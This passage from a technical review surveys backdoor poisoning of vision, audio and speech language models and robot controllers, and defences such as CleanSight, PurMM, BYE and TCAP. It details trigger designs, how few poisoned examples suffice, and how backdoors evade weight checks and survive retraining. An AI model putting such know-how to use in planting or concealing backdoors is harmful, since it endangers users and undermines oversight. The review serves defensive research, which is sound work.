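The success rate was at least 95% for 10 of the 14 pairs in which the activating input was of a different kind from the poisoned one. ChatBridge has no text results because its text goes to the backbone without passing through the projector.

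Only the image results involve changes to the input itself. For audio, Wang, Bai and colleagues changed features computed from the recording. For text, they changed the numbers that ImageBind produced for a text, so the text column doesn't describe anything a user could type. They call the text test a diagnostic because real words can't vary continuously.

Those image changes were also fairly large, up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, four times the limit in BadVision. With a limit of 8, images still activated the backdoor in the image-poisoned PandaGPT projector 92.5% of the time, but the rate fell to 14.5% for the text-poisoned projector and 1.5% for the audio-poisoned one. An image can therefore trigger a backdoor planted through text or audio, but this takes a more visible change to the image.

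#### The clean projector does almost as well

Unlike *Under the Skin*, this study included an attempt to steer an unpoisoned model. The experimenters optimised inputs directly against PandaGPT with its original projector, using the same target phrase.

| Altered input | Clean projector, direct optimisation (%) | Image-poisoned projector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 81.5 | 99.5 |
| Audio | 98.5 | 99.2 |
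| Text | 99.2 | 99.4 |

Poisoning raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for images, but by less than one point for audio and text, the two cases in which the backdoor crosses between kinds of input. When the projector was poisoned with audio, altered images succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for images optimised against the clean projector.

High success across different kinds of input is therefore weak evidence of a shared backdoor, because most of that success is possible without one. Poisoning mainly makes the attack more convenient. Direct optimisation needs repeated feedback from the complete model, but an attacker who planted the backdoor already knows which region to aim for and can prepare inputs without access to the deployed system.

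The two columns also differ in method, since one search targets the phrase and the other targets the region. Wang, Bai and colleagues don't report a closer control, which would target the same region through the clean projector. The backbone is frozen, so it would presumably respond the same way to vectors from that region whichever projector produced them. If inputs could reach the region just as easily through the clean projector, the change in the projector's weights would matter less than the success rates suggest.

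The study is relevant to the earlier question of why the projector failed in ImgTrojan, where it had to memorise 92 unrelated pictures. Here the projector learned poisoned examples that all came from one sample. The training loss fell to about 0.008 with 50 variants of the sample, but stayed near 2.4 with the sample alone. A projector can evidently learn to single out one picture when it gets enough variations of it, though this doesn't show that it could do the same for 92.

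#### How visible the backdoor is

None of the unaltered inputs produced the phrase, and caption scores barely changed. Both tests covered only the kind of input used to poison the model, so unaltered inputs of other kinds might still produce the phrase.

The poisoned weights had a cosine similarity to the clean ones of 0.998 for the image-poisoned projector and above 0.97 for the other two. The paper presents this as evidence of stealth, but cosine similarity makes a substantial change look small. If a weight update is perpendicular to the original weights and r times their size, then

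cosine similarity = 1 / √(1 + r²)

The update to the audio-poisoned projector was 23.8% of the size of the original weights, which gives a similarity of 0.973. The image-poisoned projector changed by only 6.4%. Anyone with the official file would detect either change at once. The paper doesn't compare the poisoned projectors with ones that had ordinary fine-tuning, which would be more useful because it would show whether a change of 6% or 24% is unusual.

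#### Repairing the projector

The experimenters tried two repairs on the image-poisoned projector: further training on clean data, and pruning, which removes units that seem inactive or suspicious. They used SPICE, a score that checks whether a caption mentions the right objects, attributes and relations, to measure how much the repairs harmed the captions.

| Repair | Image success (%) | Audio success (%) | Text success (%) | SPICE |
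|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 0.185 |
| Clean training, 20 passes | 81.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.188 |
| Pruning 30% | 96.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0.171 |
| Pruning 40% | 4.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 0.165 |

Clean training did not reduce caption quality but left the attack mostly intact. Pruning 40% nearly stopped the attack for images and greatly weakened it for audio and text, but lowered the caption score by about 11%. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that the defences fail unless they do substantial damage, though an 11% loss might be acceptable to some users.

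The high success rates after repair are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether the attacker prepared the inputs before or after the repair. If the same altered inputs still worked on the repaired projector, the poisoned mapping had survived. If the attacker prepared new inputs for the repaired projector, their success might show only that the region was still reachable and that the frozen backbone still responded to it. Pruning and retraining a clean projector in the same way would have helped distinguish these explanations.

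Compressing images as JPEG files before they reached the encoder stopped the attack completely at first, but once the attacker accounted for the compression, the success rate returned to between 82.5% and 93%. This defence acts on the altered image and does not change the projector.

### Where a backdoor is stored and what activates it

Together with the earlier attacks, the two studies show that the activating input is a poor guide to the altered weights.

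| Attack | Weights changed | Input used for poisoning | Input that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision | Vision encoder | Images | Images |
| *ProjLens* | Projector | Images | Images |
| *Under the Skin* | Language backbone | Text | Text, and images in some models |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | Projector | Images, audio or text | All three, in PandaGPT and NExT-GPT |

The models from *Under the Skin* use the official vision encoder and projector, so only a change to the backbone can remove the backdoor. If a defender found an image that makes such a model insult its users and replaced the encoder with the official version, the same image would keep working. Installing a different encoder with a matching projector might disable that image, because the attacker fitted it to the old encoder. But the typed trigger would still work, and the attacker could try to prepare another image.

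Replacing the encoder would also leave the poisoned projector's altered weights in place. Testing only with images could mislead the defender in another way. In PandaGPT, images with small changes rarely activated the backdoor in a projector poisoned through audio, while sound activated it almost every time.

Before looking for the altered weights, the defender should check whether the official model also produces the insult for the same image. If it doesn't, the defender can replace the suspect model's backbone with the official one and keep the encoder and projector. For a backdoor like the one in *Under the Skin*, this should stop both the image and the typed trigger from working.

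## CleanSight: how a poisoned projector redirects attention in an untouched language model

An attacker who poisons only the projector can influence the backbone only through the visual tokens it receives. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, those tokens can draw attention away from the user's text even though the backbone has its official weights. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to build CleanSight, a defence presented at CVPR 2026. CleanSight checks the model's attention as the model processes an image and, if the pattern looks abnormal, hides some of the visual tokens from the later layers, without repairing any weights.

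### How visual tokens compete with text for attention

When the backbone is about to write a word, each attention head compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k from every position so far. The share of attention that position j receives is

attention to j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The shares add up to 1, so a token that gains attention takes it from the others.

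The backbone computes each key by multiplying the position's current vector by a fixed matrix. In the first layer, a visual token's vector comes straight from the projector. A poisoned projector can therefore raise a token's score without changing the backbone's weights, and the effect carries into later layers.

This invented example has two prompt words and two visual tokens. The trigger raises visual token B's score (the exponent in the formula) from 1 to 4.

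| Position | Score, clean image | Attention, clean image | Score, triggered image | Attention, triggered image | Triggered image, after averaging over visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt word 1 | 2 | 36.6% | 2 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Prompt word 2 | 2 | 36.6% | 2 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Visual token A | 1 | 13.4% | 1 | 3.8% | 39.8% |
| Visual token B | 1 | 13.4% | 4 | 75.7% | 39.8% |

The prompt's scores stay the same, but its share of attention falls from 73% to about 20%. Zhang and colleagues call this attention stealing. In the middle layers of a normal vision-language model, the image receives much less attention than the text. Triggered images reversed this pattern in their poisoned models, and the visual tokens in the trigger region gained the most attention.

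*ProjLens* found that poisoning shifts all visual tokens in the same direction, but neither study tested whether that shift raises the trigger's scores.

### Evening out the attention

The main experiment changed the attention weights directly. Zhang and colleagues blended the output's attention to the visual tokens with a uniform distribution:

new attention to j = (1 − s) × old attention to j + s × average attention per visual token

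At s = 0 attention is unchanged, and at s = 1 every visual token receives the same amount. Attack success fell rapidly as s increased, and at s = 1 the backdoor no longer worked, although the trigger was still in the image.

In the last column of the invented example, full averaging gives tokens A and B equal attention, but the image keeps its 80% share and the prompt's share does not increase. If the experiment averaged the weights this way, the backdoor disappeared without any attention returning directly to the text. This suggests that the backdoor depends on the backbone attending to particular visual tokens, and that the prompt's loss of attention may be a side effect.

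Averaging may also leave the model unable to pick out any detail in an image, whether a trigger or a traffic light, because the model then attends equally to every part. The published comparison reports only attack success, so it doesn't show whether the model could still answer questions about the image.

### Distorting the pixels

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues flipped, shrank and rotated the images. These distortions barely reduced the attack's success in LLaVA, although they worked better against a CLIP model that had learned its backdoor while training from scratch. The researchers conclude that the backdoor depends on abnormal attention rather than low-level visual features.

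The table gives attack success rates in percent for two of the paper's four datasets, and the full results are more mixed. ZIP, often the strongest of the five pixel-based defences tested in the paper, blurs an image and then rebuilds it with an image-generating model.

| Attack | Trigger | VQAv2, no defence | VQAv2, ZIP | VQAv2, CleanSight | Flickr8k, no defence | Flickr8k, ZIP | Flickr8k, CleanSight |
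|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Patch | 100 | 80.5 | 0 | 99.6 | 58.1 | 1.6 |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 100 | 84.8 | 0 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 2.3 |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern, different for each image | 98.8 | 74.2 | 0 | 92.1 | 52.3 | 0 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 100 | 7.0 | 0 | 98.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| TrojVLM | Patch | 100 | 85.9 | 3.1 | 94.9 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| VLOOD | Patch | 100 | 95.3 | 0 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 2.2 |

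ZIP nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor, so WaNet clearly depended on a visual feature that image processing could destroy. Every image backdoor must depend on some visual feature, because the trigger reaches the model only as pixels. Where ZIP failed, it may have left enough of the trigger intact to activate the backdoor.

Some of the high success rates under distortion may not depend on the trigger, because the distortion itself apparently activated the backdoor. When images were flipped, shrunk and rotated for the ISSBA model on VQAv2, the attack succeeded every time, but the model's score on clean images fell from 65.5 to 9.4. Zhang and colleagues report that where pixel-based defences damaged clean performance, the model often wrote the attacker's phrase for clean images too.

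### From an attention ratio to a defence

To detect a triggered image, CleanSight calculates a ratio for each attention head:

S = (total attention to visual tokens) / (total attention to prompt tokens)

In the invented example, this ratio is 0.37 for the clean image and 3.9 for the triggered one. Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio separated clean from triggered images almost perfectly in most layers of the backbone, especially layers 10 to 24. Keeping a separate ratio for each head worked better than averaging over heads, because averaging can hide a large change in a few of them.

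CleanSight uses only layers 10, 11 and 12. Layer 10 is roughly where visual information starts to influence the text in this model, according to earlier experiments that blocked attention between image and text one layer at a time. With 32 heads per layer, there are 96 ratios for each input. CleanSight compares them with the ratios for 200 clean images:

deviation = √( Σ ((ratio − clean average) / clean standard deviation)² )

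It flags an input whose deviation exceeds that of 99% of the clean images.

For a flagged input, CleanSight finds every visual token that receives more than 0.0001 of any head's attention in layer 12. It then adds a large negative number to those tokens' attention scores in all later layers, which reduces the attention they receive to almost zero for the rest of the answer.

Across the four datasets and six attacks, this lowered success rates from at least 92% to at most 4.7%. Clean performance usually changed by only a few points, but with VLOOD the score on OKVQA, a question-answering dataset, fell from 66.5 to 53.3, and the caption score on Flickr8k from 104.2 to 85.9.

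The defence also worked at lower poison rates. When only 1% of the 3,000 training examples carried the BadNet patch, the attack on LLaVA's projector succeeded every time without CleanSight, which reduced its success rate to zero. Thirty examples were therefore enough for the projector to learn a backdoor with a shared patch. This makes it more likely that ImgTrojan's projector failed to learn its backdoor because the poisoned pictures were unrelated than because the poison rate was 1%. At 0.1%, or three examples, none of the three attacks tested succeeded.

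#### How much of the image the defence hides

CleanSight's masking may be less selective than it sounds. A head that spread 5.8% of its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 visual tokens would put every token above the 0.0001 threshold, and one such head out of 32 would be enough to mask the whole image. The paper doesn't report how many tokens CleanSight masks.

Applying the masking to every input, flagged or not, produced a substantial drop of about 9 to 14 points on clean VQAv2 images compared with the full method, though the model could still answer many questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the backbone has already absorbed most of the ordinary image content by the time the masking starts. If so, the backbone must use the trigger later than it uses most of the picture, since masking after layer 12 still stops the backdoor.

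Raising the threshold tenfold also cut attack success to nearly zero on VQAv2, which is better evidence that the trigger acts through a limited set of tokens.

As a control, the experimenters removed a random 90% of the visual tokens, and the attacks still succeeded 98.8% to 100% of the time. This shows that removing most of the visual tokens doesn't automatically disable the backdoor. But the control isn't matched, because CleanSight may remove more than 90%.

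The control also indicates that the trigger's signal had spread. A 30-by-30-pixel patch in the corner of a 336-pixel image touches at most nine of LLaVA's squares. Randomly removing 90% of the tokens would remove all nine in about 39% of images (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), yet the BadNet attack never failed. Other tokens must also have carried enough of the signal to trigger the attack, because either the encoder or the backbone's early layers had mixed information across squares.

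#### What the masking establishes

Zhang and colleagues argue that attention stealing causes the backdoor behaviour, because the behaviour stops when they suppress the tokens that receive unusual attention. But masking a token removes its content as well as its share of attention. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor depends on later layers having access to those tokens, but not that it depends on taking attention from the prompt. Restoring the prompt's normal share of attention while leaving the trigger tokens readable could test the second claim separately.

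The masking also does not show where training stored the backdoor, because it acts after layer 12 of the official backbone, while the altered weights are in the projector.

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the model's predicted next word through the backbone's layers. For a question whose correct answer was "Yes", the prediction with clean images increasingly favoured that word from about layer 11. With triggered images, it gradually shifted to "You", the first word of the attacker's phrase, in layers 24 to 32. One backdoor can thus involve altered weights in the projector, abnormal attention in the middle of the backbone and a visible change of answer near the end.

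In one test, Zhang and colleagues also tried to hide the attention pattern by penalising uneven attention over the visual tokens during poisoned training. The resulting attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time without a defence and never with CleanSight. They take this as evidence that an attacker cannot conceal the redirection without destroying the backdoor. However, the paper doesn't report how even the attention became. If it became nearly uniform, these attacks would be evidence that a backdoor doesn't always need attention to concentrate strongly on a few tokens.

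### The same sign after training other weights

Three other defences that use attention to find backdoors were tested on models poisoned through LoRA. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B with LoRA at a poison rate of 10%, using a black square in the centre of the image as the trigger. Attention looked normal in the shallow layers but concentrated on the square in deeper layers.

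In each layer, the PurMM defence groups visual tokens by how much attention they receive and selects the group with the most. It then narrows the selection to tokens close to those selected in the deeper half of the network, sets these to zero at the backbone's input and generates the answer again. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the attack success rate for LLaVA fell from 99.6% to 0.8%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%. The defence worked less well for InternVL, where attacks still succeeded 31.5% of the time on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, and 27.3% of the time on Flickr30k captions.

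In CleanSight's experiments, only the projector was trained, yet a strong attention effect appeared in the middle layers of the unchanged language backbone. The depth at which an attention effect appears is therefore not evidence of which layers' weights were altered. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues' attention maps don't support their inference that fine-tuning reinforces the backdoor mainly in the middle and deep layers.

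#### Concentration on a few tokens

BYE, a method for cleaning training data, looks for the same kind of concentration. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, measured it with entropy:

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

where aⱼ is visual token j's share of the attention to the image. Attention spread evenly over all 576 tokens has an entropy of about 6.4, while attention spread evenly over only four has an entropy of about 1.4. BYE fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, selects the layers in which the entropy scores form two well-separated groups, and discards the examples in the low-entropy group. It then fine-tunes again on the remaining data.

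Rong and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, and their training formula places the trainable weights in the language backbone. On four datasets, BYE lowered attack success against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 83–99.9% to at most 1.4%. But retraining without most of the poisoned examples should weaken a backdoor however one identifies them. The result shows that low entropy is a useful sign of poisoned data, but it doesn't show that the backdoor needs concentrated attention.

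Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) found in *TCAP* that this sign is not universal. They also trained with LoRA, using newer models and several kinds of trigger. The table gives F1 scores in percent for finding poisoned training examples on ScienceQA.

| Model | BYE, patch | TCAP, patch | BYE, faint overlay | TCAP, faint overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 97.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 6.7 | 99.9 | 2.8 | 98.9 |
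| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.1 | 96.4 | 15.9 | 95.0 |

An overlay covers the whole image, so a model may detect it from many tokens without needing to concentrate on a few. BYE's failure with patches in the two newer models is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models don't necessarily concentrate their attention on the trigger as earlier ones did.

#### Changes in a few heads

TCAP's measure is closer to CleanSight's ratio. It tracks how each head splits its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. When a trigger was present, a few heads in the deeper layers shifted attention from the system instructions to the image, while others did the opposite. TCAP selects the heads whose attention to the system instructions best separates the training examples into groups, then combines their votes.

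Liu and colleagues propose that the first group of heads extracts the trigger and helps the attack bypass safety instructions, while the second keeps the output coherent. They didn't test this by changing those heads. The target phrase in their experiments was "Backdoor Attack!", which a model could write without violating any safety instruction, so the proposed bypass seems unnecessary there.

TCAP also identified poisoned examples perfectly in all three models when the trigger was a text prefix, "Hello!". The encoder and projector never receive the user's text, so only the backbone could have learned to respond to this trigger. The attention changes TCAP detects can therefore occur when the backdoor is in the backbone, just as those CleanSight detects can occur when it is in the projector.

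Attention to triggers also occurs in text-only models. Lyu describes an attack that deliberately trains attention heads to focus on the trigger words, and suggests that defenders could look for the attack in the attention weights.

### Why attention cannot identify the poisoned component

The four methods use different measurements on models with different trained weights.

| Method | Weights trained in the poisoned models | Abnormal pattern | Response |
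|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSight | Projector in the main tests, LoRA in one further test | More attention to the image relative to the prompt, clearest in layers 10–24 | Masks visual tokens in later layers |
| PurMM | LoRA modules | Concentration on the trigger in deeper layers | Sets visual tokens to zero and answers again |
| BYE | LoRA modules in the backbone | Concentration on a few visual tokens in some layers | Removes training examples and retrains |
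| TCAP | LoRA modules, including in the backbone | Shifts between instructions, image and text in a few deeper heads | Removes training examples and retrains |

These differences make it risky to compare the reported layers directly. CleanSight's ratio can rise even if attention remains spread over the whole picture. BYE's entropy can fall without any change in the image's total share of attention. PurMM's evidence for a deeper effect comes mostly from attention maps of selected layers.

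Testing the same defence on models with different trained weights provides stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight on a LLaVA model poisoned through LoRA, and it reduced the success rates of three attacks from 100%, 100% and 98.4% to 5.1%, 0% and 3.0%. They don't specify which components received the LoRA modules, so this test alone doesn't establish that the backbone had changed.

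Yang and colleagues did the reverse by applying PurMM, a defence developed on LoRA-poisoned models, to a LLaVA model with only a poisoned projector. PurMM reduced the BadNet patch's success rate from 99.4% to zero. The attention pattern supports the same defence in both settings, so it is a sign that a trigger is active but can't be used to identify which weights an attacker changed.

CleanSight's defence doesn't require locating the poison, which helps someone who only wants to block the attack but limits its use for repairing the model. Abnormal attention in layer 12, for example, would be a poor reason to replace that layer, because it already had its official weights in the main CleanSight experiments.

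### TrojVLM and the weights left behind

Yang and colleagues also compared the two test-time defences on TrojVLM. For each attack, they ran both defences on the same projector-poisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B model, with COCO images and the official code's default settings.

| Defence | BadNet success (%) | TrojVLM success (%) | Time per query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
| PurMM | 0.0 | 50.0 | 4.7 |
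| CleanSight | 0.0 | 11.7 | 2.2 |

The 11.7% is higher than any figure in CleanSight's main tests, where TrojVLM succeeded on none of the COCO images after the defence. The two papers share three authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. However, the models were poisoned at different rates: Yang and colleagues used 10% for this attack, while CleanSight's main tests used 50%.

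Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the random position of the inserted phrase, which they think makes the attention change less pronounced. The CleanSight results cast some doubt on this, because VLOOD also inserts its phrase into the normal answer, and CleanSight reduced VLOOD's success to at most 2.2%. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that TrojVLM's extra loss term, which preserves the meaning of the output, entangles the backdoor with the ordinary task. Neither paper tests its explanation. Retraining TrojVLM without the extra term, or with the phrase always at the start of the caption, would help distinguish the two explanations.

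Even when these defences block every triggered image, the projector's weights remain poisoned. If someone copies the model and runs it without CleanSight or PurMM, the trigger will work again. In this comparison, CleanSight also adds about 50% to the time each query takes, and PurMM adds 219%. Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, changes the projector's weights once, before deployment, and no TrojVLM attacks succeeded after this change in the same test.

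## Freezing and swapping components in a speech model

Attention patterns don't reveal which component an attacker poisoned. A more direct approach is to freeze or swap components one at a time and measure attack success. The most systematic experiment of this kind used sound instead of images. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (later revised and retitled *Where Do Backdoors Live?*), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model that answers questions about recordings. Like LLaVA, the model has an encoder, a projector and a language backbone.

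No published study appears to have run the full set of experiments on a vision-language model. *BackdoorVLM* comes closest, but its component test has no projector-only run and never reuses a poisoned part in a new model.

### The speech model and its trigger

The experiments use a modified version of SpeechLLM, an open model. Its encoder, WavLM Large, has 24 layers and turns a recording into a sequence of vectors. The projector has three convolutional layers, so it can combine neighbouring moments of sound, whereas LLaVA's projector handles each vector separately. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, receives the projector's output along with the written instruction. Ordinary training changes the last 15 layers of WavLM, the whole projector and the LoRA modules added to TinyLlama, whose original weights stay frozen.

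The trigger is a typewriter click that lasts 220 milliseconds and is as loud as the speech. Fortier and colleagues planted two main backdoors for the component tests, each in its own model:

- **Emotion.** The training data are recordings of actors who read sentences in one of six emotions. One click at a random moment should make the model answer "angry".
- **Transcription.** The training data are audiobook recordings. The clicks should make the model write "This is a malicious sentence." in place of the real transcript, and only an exact match counts as a success.

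The attack on transcription succeeded only when clicks ran through the whole recording, so the experimenters repeated them every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. A single click failed, as did three in a row. The experimenters poisoned about 5% of all training examples for transcription and 8% for emotion.

When all three components learned from the poisoned data, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on transcription and 99.3% on emotion. It also succeeded at least 90% of the time with three other speech encoders, but the component tests used only WavLM.

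### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the researchers froze one component from a model trained on clean data and trained the other two on poisoned data. In the second, they froze two clean components and trained only the remaining one on poisoned data. In the third, they froze one component from the fully poisoned model and trained the other two on clean data.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The revision changed several of the emotion figures, so both sets appear.

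| Experiment | Component | Transcription | Emotion, first version | Emotion, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean component frozen, the others poisoned | Encoder | 91.0 | 93.1 | 84 or more |
| | Projector | 98.7 | 95.9 | 84 or more |
| | LoRA modules | 97.2 | 100.0 | 84 or more |
| One component poisoned, the others clean and frozen | Encoder | 95.9 | 100.0 | 90.1 |
| | Projector | 59.0 | 95.9 | 85.3 |
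| | LoRA modules | 0.0 | 49.6 | 57.1 |
| One poisoned component reused, the others trained on clean data | Encoder | 0.0 | 99.9 | 63.5 |
| | Projector | 0.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| | LoRA modules | 0.0 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The first experiment shows that this attack doesn't depend on changing any particular component. The other two components learned the backdoor no matter which one the experimenters kept clean.

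In the second experiment, only the encoder could reliably learn both backdoors by itself. The LoRA modules did not learn the transcription backdoor at all and learned only part of the emotion backdoor. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the encoder is central to backdoor learning.

The projector and the LoRA modules work better together than their separate results suggest. On transcription, the projector alone reached 59.0% and the LoRA modules alone reached zero, but the two together reached 91.0% with the encoder frozen. The clean encoder's output must have carried the clicks, since the projector alone could often use them. The clean projector may then have removed most of that signal, because training on speech transcription does not reward preserving clicks. If so, the LoRA modules failed because they received too little signal, and their result does not show that the language backbone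 is a poor place for a backdoor. A classifier trained to detect clicks in the clean projector's output could test this explanation.

#### Unequal numbers of trainable weights

The comparison also favours the encoder because far more of its weights could change. A WavLM layer has about 12.6 million weights, so the 15 trainable layers have roughly 190 million. The papers don't report the size of the LoRA modules, but even a fairly large setup, with rank 16 on every weight matrix in TinyLlama's layers, would add only about 13 million trainable weights. More typical settings would add one or two million.

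The *BackdoorVLM* results suggest that this difference matters, since training every weight in LLaVA's backbone was enough to plant the refusal almost every time. The speech experiment therefore supports a claim about LoRA modules in a small language model, not about language backbones in general. Training the same number of weights in each component would make a fairer comparison.

#### How precise the emotion figures are

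Small differences in the emotion column mean little. The clean models classified 61.2% of ordinary recordings correctly, while accuracy in the component tests ranged from 46.4% to 70.6%. Fortier and colleagues attribute this spread mainly to natural variability. If they are right, attack success could also vary by several points between runs, and they report only one figure per condition.

The figure for the reused encoder fell much more, from 99.9% in the first version to 63.5% in the revision. Both figures are well above what a clean model would produce, so some of the backdoor survived in each case. But the revised result no longer supports the first version's description of nearly perfect transmission.

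### Does 17% or 19% indicate a backdoor?

A model without a backdoor can mislabel a recording as angry. Random guessing among six emotions would give "angry" 16.7% of the time. The first version of the paper reports a false-positive rate of 13.8% for the clean model and describes the results for the reused projector and LoRA modules as only slightly above chance.

The true gap may be smaller still. The published percentages fit a test set of 820 recordings, of which 680 are not angry. The attack figures of 19.12% and 17.21% correspond to 130 and 117 of those 680. The clean model's 13.78% corresponds to 113 out of 820 but doesn't match any whole number out of 680. If the 113 errors were all recordings of other emotions, the comparable rate is

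113 / 680 = 16.6%

On this reading, the model with the reused LoRA modules classified four more recordings as angry than the clean model, and the one with the reused projector classified 17 more. With 680 recordings, chance alone could move such a rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so neither result is good evidence that the backdoor survived. The 57.1% rate from poisoning the LoRA modules alone is stronger evidence of a backdoor, because it is more than three times the clean rate.

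A better control would test a clean model on recordings with the click, since the click itself might make a model more likely to label speech as angry.

### Why the emotion backdoor survived in the encoder

In the third experiment, the reused encoder kept all its poisoned weights in both tasks, but the transcription backdoor disappeared while much of the emotion backdoor remained.

The choice of target outputs probably explains this. "Angry" is an ordinary answer in the emotion data. If the poisoned encoder gives a recording with a click nearly the same features as real angry speech, a new projector and new LoRA modules trained only on clean recordings will learn from real angry speech to label those features "angry". They will then label recordings with the click "angry" too, as the attacker intended.

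The sentence "This is a malicious sentence." does not occur in the transcription data. In the original poisoned model, any distinctive pattern in the encoder's output could produce that sentence, because the later components had learned to map the pattern to it. The retrained components had no examples of this mapping, so the same pattern no longer produced the sentence.

The zero in the table also reflects a strict measure that counts only exact matches. A retrained model that produced nonsense for every recording with clicks would still score zero. The word error rate on those recordings would show whether the reused encoder still disrupted transcription.

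This experiment also differs from a plain swap because the other two components could adapt to the reused one during retraining. The zeros for transcription therefore show that no single component could preserve the backdoor when the rest were retrained on clean data, but the backdoor could still have been in one of them originally.

### Retraining the poisoned encoder

Fortier and colleagues then tried to repair the model that contained the reused emotion encoder. They unfroze either the encoder's last 15 layers or the whole encoder and trained the unfrozen layers on clean data. In the first version of the paper, attack success before the repair was 99.9%.

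| Clean data used for the repair | Encoder layers trained | Attack success on original dataset (%) | Accuracy on original dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Last 15 | 95.4 | 69.0 |
| Original dataset | All 24 | 19.1 | 69.2 |
| New dataset | Last 15 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| New dataset | All 24 | 20.6 | 22.7 |

The poisoned training had changed only the last 15 layers. Retraining those layers on the original dataset left the backdoor almost intact, while training the other nine layers as well reduced attack success to about the clean rate. If this result is right, the repair worked better when it included layers the attacker hadn't changed. The early layers may have passed on less of the click after retraining, although the experiment doesn't test this.

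However, the result needs to be replicated because it may reflect a copying error. The 19.1% attack success and 69.2% accuracy match the figures for the reused projector in the component test to two decimal places.

Training on a different emotion dataset removed the backdoor even when only the last 15 layers changed. But accuracy on the original recordings also fell close to random guessing, so the repair did not remove the backdoor selectively.

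### Reusing poisoned parts in robot models

Two studies of robot control provide further evidence about reused components. Their models take a camera image and an instruction and output movements instead of text.

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a two-stage attack. The attacker first trains the robot's perception module so that a scene containing a trigger, such as a red mug, produces very different features from the same scene without it. In one analysis, the cosine similarity between the two sets of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes the perception module and trains everything else on clean data, much as in the speech experiment with the reused encoder.

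In OpenVLA, an open robot model, average attack success was 96% to 98%, depending on the trigger. When the attacker left out the loss term that separates triggered features from clean ones, success fell to 1.2%. The attack therefore needed the poisoned features, even though the components that chose the movements had learned only from clean data.

This attack has an easier goal than either speech backdoor, because any failure of the robot's task counts towards success. The later components only need to produce bad actions when they receive features unlike any they received in training, and don't need to interpret the trigger correctly. The attack is also designed with clean training of the other components in mind, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary backdoor would survive such training.

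#### Which parts clean training changes

A customer may also fine-tune the whole robot model. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary fine-tuning changes each part of OpenVLA. The vision encoder, projector and language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than parts such as the action head, which produces the robot's movements. The researchers then planted backdoors in different sets of components and fine-tuned each model on clean data.

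| Components poisoned | Average attack success after clean fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder, projector and language backbone | 95.3 |
| Whole model | 42.2 |
| Parts that fine-tuning changes most | 10.8 |

Poisoning the whole model also allowed changes to the encoder, projector and backbone, so training could have produced the more durable backdoor, but the resulting backdoor evidently depended partly on the action head or other easily changed parts. As with the layers in ImgTrojan, a backdoor that can form in one part of a model won't necessarily form there when everything is trainable. Zhou and colleagues poisoned the encoder, projector and backbone together, so their results don't show which of the three matters most.

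The two robot studies differ on how well BadVLA survives further training. *BadVLA* reports average success rates of 91% to 98% after fine-tuning for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7% after clean fine-tuning and argue that the original attack assumes some control over the customer's training. The difference would make sense if the earlier tests kept the perception module frozen and the later ones did not.

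The robot and speech results suggest that a backdoor survives clean retraining only if enough of its altered weights remain and the retrained parts still turn its signal into the attacker's output. In the speech model, the encoder kept enough of the altered weights in both tasks, but the retrained parts still turned the signal into the attacker's output only in the emotion task.

### Poisoned recordings did not form a separate group

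The revised speech paper also examines embeddings, the vectors a model computes for each recording, when one model learns several tasks together. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming their own cluster, which a defender can find and discard. In these embeddings, poisoned recordings were not directly separable from clean ones. Isolating them took four clusters rather than two.

A model that handles several tasks has to represent many differences between recordings, such as the speaker's gender and the words spoken. Splitting the recordings into two clusters may separate them by one of these larger differences instead of by the trigger. A defender could try more clusters, but would still have to work out which ones contained the poisoned recordings.

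The trigger may still have left a usable trace. Clustering uses no labels, whereas the probe in *ProjLens* learned from labelled examples and could partly separate triggered images in a vision projector's output. For the backdoor to work, the speech model also had to distinguish recordings with clicks from those without.

### What may carry over to images

Ordinary LLaVA training freezes the vision encoder, so the speech encoder's strong results are weak evidence of where a backdoor forms in that training. The closest speech experiment kept a clean encoder frozen and trained the projector and LoRA modules, and the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on transcription. Freezing the encoder also failed to prevent the attack in *BackdoorVLM*.

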